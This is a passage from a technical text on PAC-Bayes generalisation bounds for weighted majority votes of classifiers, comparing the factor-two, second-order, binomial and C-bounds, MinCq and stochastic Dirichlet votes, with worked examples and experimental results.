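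R(vote) ≤ ( J − 2μρ(R) + μ² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives the second-order bound, and choosing the best μ gives the C-bound, so the C-bound is never looser than the second-order bound.

### Drawing a small committee

A fourth approach imitates the vote with a random committee. Draw N voters from the posterior for each picture, and let b be the probability that at least half of them err:

b = E[ Σ C(N,j) Wʲ (1−W)ᴺ⁻ʲ ], summed over j from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

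where C(N,j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of N. If W is at least 1/2, at least half the committee errs with probability at least 1/2. Markov's inequality then gives the binomial bound, R(vote) ≤ 2b. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, credit it to Shawe-Taylor and David Hardoon in 2009 and Lacasse and colleagues in 2010.

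With N = 1 this is the factor-two bound. As N grows, the committee behaves increasingly like the full vote, but the factor of two remains. For the 51 voters that err together, the bound is 0.102 at N = 1 and rises towards 0.2 for large N, although the vote's true risk is 0.1.

### Three voters and three other cases

In the earlier example of three equally weighted voters, each wrong on a different third of the pictures, W is always 1/3, so the joint error is 1/9. Two voters drawn at random are different voters with probability 2/3, and different voters disagree on two thirds of the pictures, so D = 4/9. Since W never varies, V and the C-bound are both 0.

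The table compares this case with three others. All four have two classes and equally weighted voters, and we calculate the figures as if we knew the true distribution.

| Voters | Gibbs risk | D | Factor-two | Binomial, N = 3 | Second-order | C-bound | Vote's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, wrong on separate thirds | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.519 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, each wrong on 30% independently | 0.300 | 0.416 | 0.600 | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.00002 |
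| 100, of which 51 err together on 10% | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Three, of which two err together on 60% | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 1.067 | 0.914 | 0.600 |

For independent voters, the second-order bound never falls below 4ρ(R)², which is 0.36 here, however many voters there are, while the C-bound goes to zero in inverse proportion to their number.

### Which bound is smallest?

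In the first two rows D is larger than the Gibbs risk, and in the last two it is smaller. For two classes and a Gibbs risk below 1/2, this comparison settles the order of three of the bounds. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, put earlier results together as follows:

- if D ≥ ρ(R), then C-bound ≤ second-order ≤ factor-two;
- if D < ρ(R), then factor-two ≤ C-bound ≤ second-order.

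When D = ρ(R), all three bounds are equal. Their order changes there because 4W² is smaller than 2W on pictures where a minority of the voters err and larger where a majority err. A picture with W = 1 counts as four errors in the second-order bound and two in the factor-two bound. The second-order bound is therefore tighter when errors are spread thinly over many pictures, and looser when many voters err on the same pictures.

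The binomial bound's place in this order depends on N. For the three voters with separate errors, the bound falls from 0.519 at N = 3 to 0.244 at N = 11, and is below 0.001 at N = 101.

Germain and colleagues also proved that when D ≥ ρ(R), no bound based only on ρ(R) and D can improve on the C-bound. In that case, some distribution with the same mean and variance as W makes the vote err exactly as often as the C-bound allows.

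If D < ρ(R), the factor-two bound can be improved. The vote and a randomly drawn voter give different labels with probability at most D, because the vote's label on a given picture has the largest weight, which is at least the sum of the squared weights of all the labels, and that sum is the probability that two randomly drawn voters agree. Theisen and colleagues use this to show that the vote's risk is at least ρ(R) − D. The same argument shows that it is at most ρ(R) + D. In the last row of the table, this upper limit is 0.667, compared with 0.800 from the factor-two bound.

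The two limits also quantify Catoni's remark that a posterior concentrated around one rule leaves most labels unchanged. If the average voter errs on 10% of pictures and two voters disagree on only 2%, the vote errs on between 8% and 12%, so voting can't help or hurt much.

### What is left of the C-bound on a real sample

A user doesn't know ρ(R), J or D and has to bound them from the sample, and here the C-bound loses much of its advantage. For the joint error, the learner treats each pair of voters as a single rule that errs when both voters do. The prior and posterior over pairs are π² and ρ², and the divergence between them is 2KL(ρ,π). The binary KL bound then gives

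kl(Ĵ,J) ≤ [2KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where Ĵ is the joint error on the sample. Seldin gives a slightly looser version that is easier to minimise. For the binomial bound the divergence is N·KL(ρ,π), so with N = 11 a posterior 10 nats from its prior incurs a penalty of 110 nats.

The C-bound needs an upper limit on ρ(R) and a lower limit on D. The simplest way to get them is to apply the binary KL bound to each quantity with δ/2. The next table does this for the three voters with separate errors, assuming that the sample matches the true distribution. The prior is uniform, so the KL divergence is zero, and δ = 0.01.

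| Bound | Distribution known | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 0.667 | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Binomial, N = 3 | 0.519 | 0.640 | 0.523 |
| Second-order | 0.444 | 0.629 | 0.451 |
| C-bound | 0 | 0.837 | 0.071 |

With 1,000 examples, the C-bound goes from the tightest of the four to the loosest. It is 1 minus a ratio, and in this example the numerator (1 − 2ρ(R))² and the denominator 1 − 2D are both 0.111. Allowing for sampling error changes them to 0.040 and 0.246, which raises the bound from 0 to about 0.84. The second-order bound has no such denominator. Germain and colleagues also have a method that bounds J and D together, which was usually tighter in their experiments.

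### Why low average error is the wrong target

The identity ρ(R) = J + D/2 also shows the problem with choosing the posterior only to make ρ(R) small. Viallard and colleagues point out that the Gibbs risk penalises disagreement. However, voters can correct each other's errors only when they disagree.

Suppose a fourth voter, wrong on 30% of the pictures, joins the three that err on separate thirds. The fourth is the best single voter, so the Gibbs risk ρ(R) is smallest when it has all the weight, and the majority vote then errs on 30% of the pictures. Splitting the weight evenly among the first three raises the Gibbs risk to 0.333, but their majority vote never errs.

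A KL penalty spreads the weight out, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the prior is even over the four voters and their training errors equal their true risks, each voter's weight in the Gibbs posterior depends only on its own training error, so the fourth voter gets more weight than any other at every λ above zero. Whenever it errs, one of the first three errs too, and those two together have more than half the weight. The vote therefore errs on the same 30% of pictures for every such λ, even when the weights are almost equal.

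Choosing the weights to minimise J works much better. If the fourth voter's errors are spread evenly over the three thirds, this gives it about 5% of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other three. The vote is then always right. The C-bound is zero only if the fourth voter has no weight, and that vote is also always right.

### Assuming that voters don't fail together

In practice, a majority vote rarely does worse than its average voter. Theisen and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules this out. They call a set of voters competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2, W falls between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. In other words, narrow wins for the right label must be at least as common as equally narrow defeats. They proved that the risk of a competent set's vote is at most ρ(R) and also at most 2J, which halves both Markov bounds.

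In the example where two of the three voters err together on 60% of the pictures, the voters are not competent, because W is 2/3 on those pictures and never lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Theisen and colleagues found that the competence condition nearly always held on held-out data from image, text and tabular tasks, with slight violations on two small language datasets.

At t = 1/2, the condition rules out ties by requiring that W never equal 1/2, which is hard to ensure with a few equally weighted voters. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) showed in *How many classifiers do we need?* that a slightly weaker condition and a fixed rule for breaking ties are enough.

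Kim and colleagues also replaced the constant 4 in the second-order bound with the smallest value for which the bound holds for a given set of voters. They call this value the polarisation, and it equals P(W > 1/2)/J. It is at most 2 for competent voters, and they conjecture that it is below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. This was true of all but one of the sets of such networks they tested.

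Neither idea gives a guarantee from the training sample alone. Checking competence requires held-out labels, which can be used to count how often the vote is wrong. With two classes and no ties, the polarisation and the joint error together determine the vote's risk. These results are more useful for explaining why voting usually helps than for certifying a particular vote.

### More than two classes

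With several classes, the vote can still err only if W is at least 1/2, because a label with more than half the weight always wins. The factor-two, binomial and second-order bounds therefore hold unchanged, as does the C-bound when written in terms of V.

But the vote can be right even when W is above one half. Suppose that on every picture of a sea bass, 40% of the weight goes to "sea bass", 30% to "trout" and 30% to "pike". Then W = 0.6, but the vote is right because the wrong votes are split. Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Generalization of the C-Bound to Structured Output Ensemble Methods* that, with K classes, the vote is always right if the correct label has more than half the weight, and always wrong or tied if that label has 1/K or less. Between these limits, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split among the wrong labels.

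The link between joint error and disagreement also breaks, since two voters can now disagree and both be wrong. In the example J is 0.36, while ρ(R) − D/2 is only 0.27. Anyone who used the two-class formula would underestimate the joint error. Theisen and colleagues proved that

J ≤ (2(K−1)/K) · (ρ(R) − D/2).

For K = 3 the factor is 4/3, which gives exactly 0.36 here. The limit is reached when the wrong votes are split evenly.

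Comparing D with ρ(R) is no longer a reliable way to choose a bound either. Suppose all voters are right on half the pictures and split 40–30–30, as above, on the other half. Then ρ(R) = 0.30, D = 0.33 and J = 0.18. The second-order bound is 0.72, looser than the factor-two bound of 0.60, even though disagreement exceeds the Gibbs risk. Bastian and colleagues state the ordering without limiting the number of classes, but this example shows that it is guaranteed only for two. With more classes, the second-order bound is tighter than the factor-two bound only when J is below ρ(R)/2.

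Laviolette and colleagues adapt the C-bound by replacing W with the margin M, the weight of the correct label minus the largest weight of any wrong one. The vote errs only if M ≤ 0, and if the average margin is positive the same inequality gives

R(vote) ≤ 1 − E[M]²/E[M²].

In the last example, M is 1 on half the pictures and 0.1 on the rest, so this bound is 0.40, compared with 0.69 for the version based on W. The vote's actual risk is zero. In tests on votes of decision trees, the margin version correlated more strongly with the vote's test error than the factor-two bound did (0.88 against 0.75).

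## Learning a majority vote by minimising its bound

Minimising the Gibbs risk is the wrong way to learn a majority vote, so the obvious alternative is to minimise a bound on the vote's own risk. Most methods derive this bound from pairs of voters, while a newer approach treats each whole vote as a single rule.

### Bounds for pairs of voters

The penalty for the joint error J is 2KL(ρ,π) because the log ratio for a pair of voters h and h′ is a sum:

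ln( ρ(h)ρ(h′) / (π(h)π(h′)) ) = ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(ρ(h′)/π(h′)).

Each term on the right averages to KL(ρ,π), so the penalty is 2KL(ρ,π). The disagreement D has the same penalty because it is also an average over pairs. The doubling matters little when there are few voters. With a uniform prior over 100 voters, KL(ρ,π) is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the penalty is at most 9.2 nats.

How the learner combines the estimates matters more. Germain and colleagues give an example with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 5 nats, where the sample has a Gibbs risk of 0.30, a disagreement of 0.40 and a joint error of 0.10. If these frequencies equalled the true probabilities, the C-bound would be 0.20. The table adds two bounds to theirs, calculated with the same constants.

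| Bound on the vote's risk | Value |
|---|---|
| C-bound, with ρ(R) and D bounded separately | 0.834 |
| Factor-two | 0.746 |
| C-bound, with J and D bounded together | 0.679 |
| The same, with an extra limit on J | 0.660 |
| Second-order | 0.654 |

With two classes, a pair of voters is either both wrong, in disagreement or both right, so J and D can be bounded together. A single KL divergence over these three outcomes compares their sample frequencies with their true values, and the user takes the highest C-bound among the values that remain plausible. This avoids combining the worst values of ρ(R) and D when they are unlikely to occur together.

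### The second-order method

Masegosa and colleagues start from the inequality R(vote) ≤ 4J. They bound J with the formula of Thiemann and colleagues, which gives the objective

4 · ( Ĵ/(1 − c/2) + [2KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (nc(1 − c/2)) ),

where Ĵ is the joint error on the sample and c is any number between 0 and 2. For given weights, there is a formula for the best c. For a given c, the objective is convex in the weights if all pairs use the same examples, because Ĵ is the average of W² and W is linear in the weights. The learner can therefore alternate between updating c and improving the weights by gradient descent.

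In experiments with random forests, Masegosa and colleagues found that minimising the factor-two bound typically increased the vote's test error, while minimising the second-order bound typically did not.

For two classes, the paper also gives a version that replaces the joint error J with ρ(R) − D/2 and estimates the disagreement D from unlabelled pictures. This helps only if there are far more unlabelled pictures than labelled ones. The joint error is often close to zero, where its bound tightens quickly as data accumulate, but the disagreement usually isn't, so its bound tightens more slowly.

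### MinCq

Germain and colleagues' algorithm, MinCq, aims to minimise the C-bound. With the two labels written as +1 and −1, the margin of a vote on a picture is 1 − 2W, and the C-bound is 1 minus the squared average margin divided by the average squared margin. Germain and colleagues found that minimising the C-bound on the sample overfits and tends to give solutions with both averages close to zero.

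The ratio in the C-bound is hard to estimate when the average margin is small. If three equally weighted voters each err on a separate third of the pictures, the margin is 1/3 everywhere. We can then add an opposite for each voter, which always gives the other label, and give the voters only slightly more weight than their opposites, so that the margin falls to 1/30 everywhere. The vote is the same and the C-bound is still zero, but a sampling error of 0.02 in the average margin is now 60% of its value, up from 6%.

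MinCq therefore fixes the average margin at a chosen value μ. It uses k voters and their opposites with a uniform prior, and requires each voter and its opposite to keep a combined weight of 1/k. Let vᵢ be the weight of voter i minus the weight of its opposite. Let aᵢ be the sample average of y·hᵢ(x), where y is the correct label, and cᵢⱼ the sample average of hᵢ(x)·hⱼ(x). MinCq then solves the problem

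minimise Σ vᵢvⱼcᵢⱼ, subject to Σ vᵢaᵢ = μ and −1/k ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/k.

The first sum is the average squared margin and the second is the average margin. This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can solve it. The user chooses μ by cross-validation.

The restriction on weights takes the place of a KL penalty. Germain and colleagues had tried to minimise C-bound guarantees that included the penalty, but it outweighed the C-bound. Replacing a voter by its opposite turns its risk p into 1 − p and its training error q into 1 − q, which leaves kl(q,p) unchanged. Moving weight between a voter and its opposite therefore doesn't change the average of kl(r(h),R(h)), so the proof needs no change of measure and the bound contains no KL penalty. The restriction excludes no vote, because rescaling the differences vᵢ makes any set of weights satisfy it.

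Masegosa and colleagues object that if a voter and its opposite are both poor, the posterior can't move their weight to better voters. It can make the two cancel out by splitting the weight evenly between them, but this lowers the average margin and so loosens any certificate.

Germain and colleagues tested MinCq on 45 tasks of telling two MNIST digits apart, with 500 training examples each. One version used decision stumps, which compare a single measurement with a threshold. A statistical test gave a 99% probability that this version is more accurate on such tasks than AdaBoost, a standard boosting algorithm, with stumps. MinCq minimises the C-bound on the sample, and the guarantee for the resulting vote can be vacuous even if the vote is accurate.

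### Minimising the C-bound's guarantee

Viallard and colleagues used gradient descent to minimise three guarantees for the C-bound. Two bound ρ(R) and D separately, one with the square-root form and the other with binary KL. If the upper limit on ρ(R) reaches 1/2, the bound stays at 1 and its gradient is zero, so the algorithms add a steep penalty near that point. The third bounds J and D together. At each step, its algorithm finds the plausible values of J and D with the highest C-bound, then changes the weights to make those values implausible.

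The comparison covered 16 two-class tasks. The voters were 100 decision trees trained on half the training data, with a uniform prior over the trees. The other half determined the weights and the bound, at δ = 0.05. The table also includes CB-Boost, which minimises the C-bound on the sample by adding voters one at a time.

| Method | Average test error | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-two | 0.083 | 0.313 |
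| C-bound, J and D together | 0.059 | 0.378 |
| Second-order | 0.059 | 0.393 |
| CB-Boost | 0.061 | 0.405 |
| C-bound, separate, binary KL | 0.065 | 0.434 |
| C-bound, separate, square-root | 0.062 | 0.526 |
| MinCq | 0.078 | 0.925 |

The factor-two method had the lowest average bound and the highest average test error. MinCq was too slow for the larger datasets, so it learned from only 400 examples on those, which put it at a disadvantage.

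The results of Viallard and colleagues don't support their claim that their joint method tends to give tighter bounds than the second-order method. The second-order bound was lower on 12 of the 16 tasks and equal on one. The joint method's average bound is lower only because of three small datasets, on one of which the second-order bound was 1.19.

### Drawing a whole vote at random

All these methods bound a surrogate, a quantity that is at least as large as the vote's risk. Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, avoid surrogates by treating each whole majority vote, with its own vector of weights θ, as a single rule. The prior and posterior are then distributions over weight vectors, which Bastian and colleagues call the hyper-prior and the hyper-posterior. The ordinary binary KL bound limits the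 average risk of a vote drawn from the hyper-posterior, without a factor of 2 or 4. For two classes, the bound applies directly to the vote's risk. With more classes, Zantedeschi and colleagues count every picture with W ≥ 1/2 as an error, which may overstate the risk but never understates it.

They use Dirichlet distributions, a standard choice for weights that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number αⱼ per voter, and its density is proportional to the product of θⱼ^(αⱼ−1). The average weight of voter j is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the α's. The larger the sum, the closer the drawn weights stay to their averages. If every α equals 1, all weight vectors are equally likely.

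This choice makes the risk easy to calculate. On a given picture, let A be the sum of the α's of the voters that are wrong and B the sum for those that are right. The total weight W of the wrong voters then follows a beta distribution with parameters A and B, and the drawn vote errs with probability P(W ≥ 1/2). This formula is differentiable, so gradient descent can minimise the bound. If the derivatives are too slow to compute, the learner can draw some weight vectors and average their errors, replacing the 0–1 loss with a steep smooth curve.

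The three voters with errors on separate thirds show how large the gain can be. We again assume that the sample matches the true distribution, and use a flat hyper-prior (1, 1, 1), n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. With the hyper-posterior (30, 30, 30), the stochastic vote has a risk of 0.0007 and a divergence of 2.6 nats. The resulting bound is 0.014, compared with 0.629 for the best surrogate bound for these voters in the previous section.

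The divergence can become much larger with more voters. Once the α's are large, multiplying them all by e adds about (k−1)/2 nats for k voters. For 100 voters, tripling the α's would add about 54 nats, whereas the divergence of a distribution over the voters themselves from a uniform prior is at most 4.6 nats.

The stochastic vote has to draw new weights for every picture. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) relates its risk to the risk of the deterministic vote that uses the average weights. Whenever the average vote errs, the wrong voters have at least half of the total α, so the stochastic vote errs on the same picture with probability at least 1/2. The average vote's risk is therefore at most twice the stochastic vote's risk. With three voters that each have α = 30, the factor is almost 1, because the average vote errs only if two voters are wrong, and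 then the stochastic vote errs 99.9% of the time. With many unequal voters, some group of them usually has almost exactly half the weight, which moves the factor towards 2.

### Certifying one drawn vote

Bastian and colleagues instead draw one weight vector, keep it, and certify that vote. They apply the idea of Catoni's single-draw theorem to weight vectors, with binary KL in place of his Φ. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample and the draw together,

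kl(r(θ),R(θ)) ≤ [ ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) + ln(2√n/δ) ]/n,

where r(θ) and R(θ) are the empirical and true risks of the drawn vote. The penalty depends on the particular θ, which can make training unstable. A second version uses the Rényi divergence of order s > 1,

D_s(ρ,π) = ln( π[(ρ/π)^s] ) / (s−1),

which depends only on the two distributions. The right-hand side then becomes

[ D_s(ρ,π) + ((2s−1)/(s−1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ]/n.

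In the three-voter example with the hyper-posterior (10, 10, 10), about 91% of draws give every voter less than half the weight, and those votes never err. In the other 9%, one voter decides every picture and the vote errs a third of the time. For a draw with exactly even weights, the density-ratio bound is 0.011 and the Rényi bound at s = 1.5 is 0.027. The Rényi bound is larger because its confidence term is 4 ln(2/δ) ≈ 21.2 nats, compared with ln(1/δ) ≈ 4.6 nats in the density-ratio bound. Its divergence term D_s is only 1.7 nats, which is smaller than the log ratio of 2.5.

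For each small batch of data, the training algorithm draws a weight vector from the current hyper-posterior, measures the resulting vote's errors on the batch with a smooth loss, computes the bound and adjusts the α's to lower it. After training, it draws the final weights and calculates the certificate from their vote's 0–1 loss on the whole training set.

The guarantee holds for only one final draw. A user who draws ten votes and keeps the one with the best certificate must divide δ by 10, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the density-ratio penalty.

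### Training the voters on the other half

Stumps with fixed thresholds are too weak for tasks such as recognising digits, so the voters themselves have to be learned. Viallard and colleagues used half the data to train the trees and the other half to learn their weights. Bastian and colleagues instead train one forest on each half. For each forest, they use the other half to learn a hyper-posterior over its trees, draw a vote from that hyper-posterior and bound the vote's risk. Each bound is valid because neither the voters nor the hyper-prior depend on the examples used to compute it. They give each bound a failure probability of δ/2 and use the convexity of binary KL to combine the two into a bound on the average risk of the two votes.

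That average is the risk of a predictor that picks one of the two votes at random for each picture. If the bound is 16%, one vote could still have a risk of up to 32%. A user who deploys only one vote needs the separate bound from that vote's own half. Neither bound applies to a larger vote that pools the trees of both forests.

### What the experiments found

Bastian and colleagues tested these methods on nine two-class datasets with stumps and six multiclass datasets with random forests. They trained on 80% of each dataset, with δ = 0.05, s = 1.5 and every α in the hyper-prior equal to 0.5, and averaged the results over ten runs. Each cell below gives the bound and then the test error, in per cent.

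| Dataset | Second-order | Binomial, N = 100 | Stochastic vote | One vote, density ratio | One vote, Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 21.0 / 4.6 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 4.7 / 1.3 | 6.0 / 1.9 | 6.6 / 2.0 |
| Haberman | 110.6 / 24.4 | 80.4 / 26.5 | 42.2 / 26.7 | 51.5 / 26.8 | 54.8 / 28.6 |
| Adult | 53.3 / 17.0 | 41.0 / 16.2 | 24.8 / 22.3 | 26.8 / 24.1 | 27.3 / 24.1 |
| Splice | 63.7 / 12.8 | 46.4 / 7.1 | 32.1 / 14.4 | 29.3 / 10.1 | 31.7 / 10.6 |
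| Pendigits | 17.4 / 3.0 | 9.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 3.4 | 5.1 / 3.4 | 6.0 / 3.4 |
| Protein | 138.6 / 63.5 | 127.3 / 59.3 | 59.0 / 54.8 | 59.2 / 55.4 | 60.3 / 55.0 |
| MNIST | 44.8 / 14.3 | 30.8 / 14.5 | 15.9 / 14.9 | 16.0 / 14.8 | 16.6 / 14.8 |

The certificates for whole votes are much tighter than the surrogate bounds on every dataset. Keeping a single vote instead of redrawing the weights usually raises the bound only slightly. On the six multiclass datasets, the density-ratio bound is at most 0.3 points above the stochastic vote's. The largest gap, 9.3 points, is on Haberman, which has only 306 examples. On Splice, the density-ratio bound is lower than the stochastic vote's, but the latter had a standard deviation of 23 points across runs.

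Bastian and colleagues' conclusion that the test errors are comparable is fair for the multiclass datasets but not for all the others. The binomial method had the lowest test error on seven of the nine two-class datasets. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, both single-vote methods had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in that dataset do, so these votes were probably giving everyone the same label. Their certificates are valid and fairly tight, but the binomial method's vote is far more useful, even with a bound of 41%.

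The Rényi version trained faster than both stochastic methods on every dataset. On Adult it took 438 seconds, compared with 1,795 for the exact stochastic method and 1,159 for the method that averages over drawn votes. On the multiclass datasets it was only 5–10% faster than the averaging method. The density-ratio version was faster than the averaging method on 8 of the 15 datasets.

An ordinary test set would give a slightly tighter bound on MNIST. Each half of the training data has 28,000 images. If a vote trained on one half misclassifies 14.8% of the other half, the binomial test-set bound is about 15.2%, compared with 16.0% for the density-ratio method.

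### Which prior suits a vote?

The priors in these methods give every voter the same weight, or every voter the same α, and any knowledge of the data enters through the voters. Catoni's argument for the average posterior applies directly to weight vectors. For a fixed learner and a bound that is linear in the divergence, the best hyper-prior is the average hyper-posterior over samples, which the experiments do not try to approximate. Cross-splitting would allow a learned hyper-prior, but the half that trained a forest is of little use for choosing the weights, because fully grown trees fit their own training data almost perfectly.

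Localisation also suits priors over weight vectors better than priors over voters. Reweighting a prior over voters by exp(−βR) favours voters that are individually accurate, which is the wrong target for a majority vote. Over weight vectors, R is the risk of the whole vote, so the same reweighting favours votes whose members correct each other's errors. Germain and colleagues cite Catoni's localised priors as an earlier way of avoiding the KL term, but unlike localisation, MinCq's restriction never favours voters with a low risk.

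Catoni's argument also shows that the factor of 2 in the penalty for pairs isn't always necessary. The factor comes from using the product prior π² over pairs. But the bound allows any prior over pairs fixed in advance, and the best one is the average of ρ² over samples. Suppose a learner puts all its weight on voter A for half of the samples and on voter B for the rest. With an even prior over the two voters, the penalty 2KL(ρ,π) is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats. A prior that gives probability 1/2 to the pair (A, A) and 1/2 to (B, B) reduces it to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
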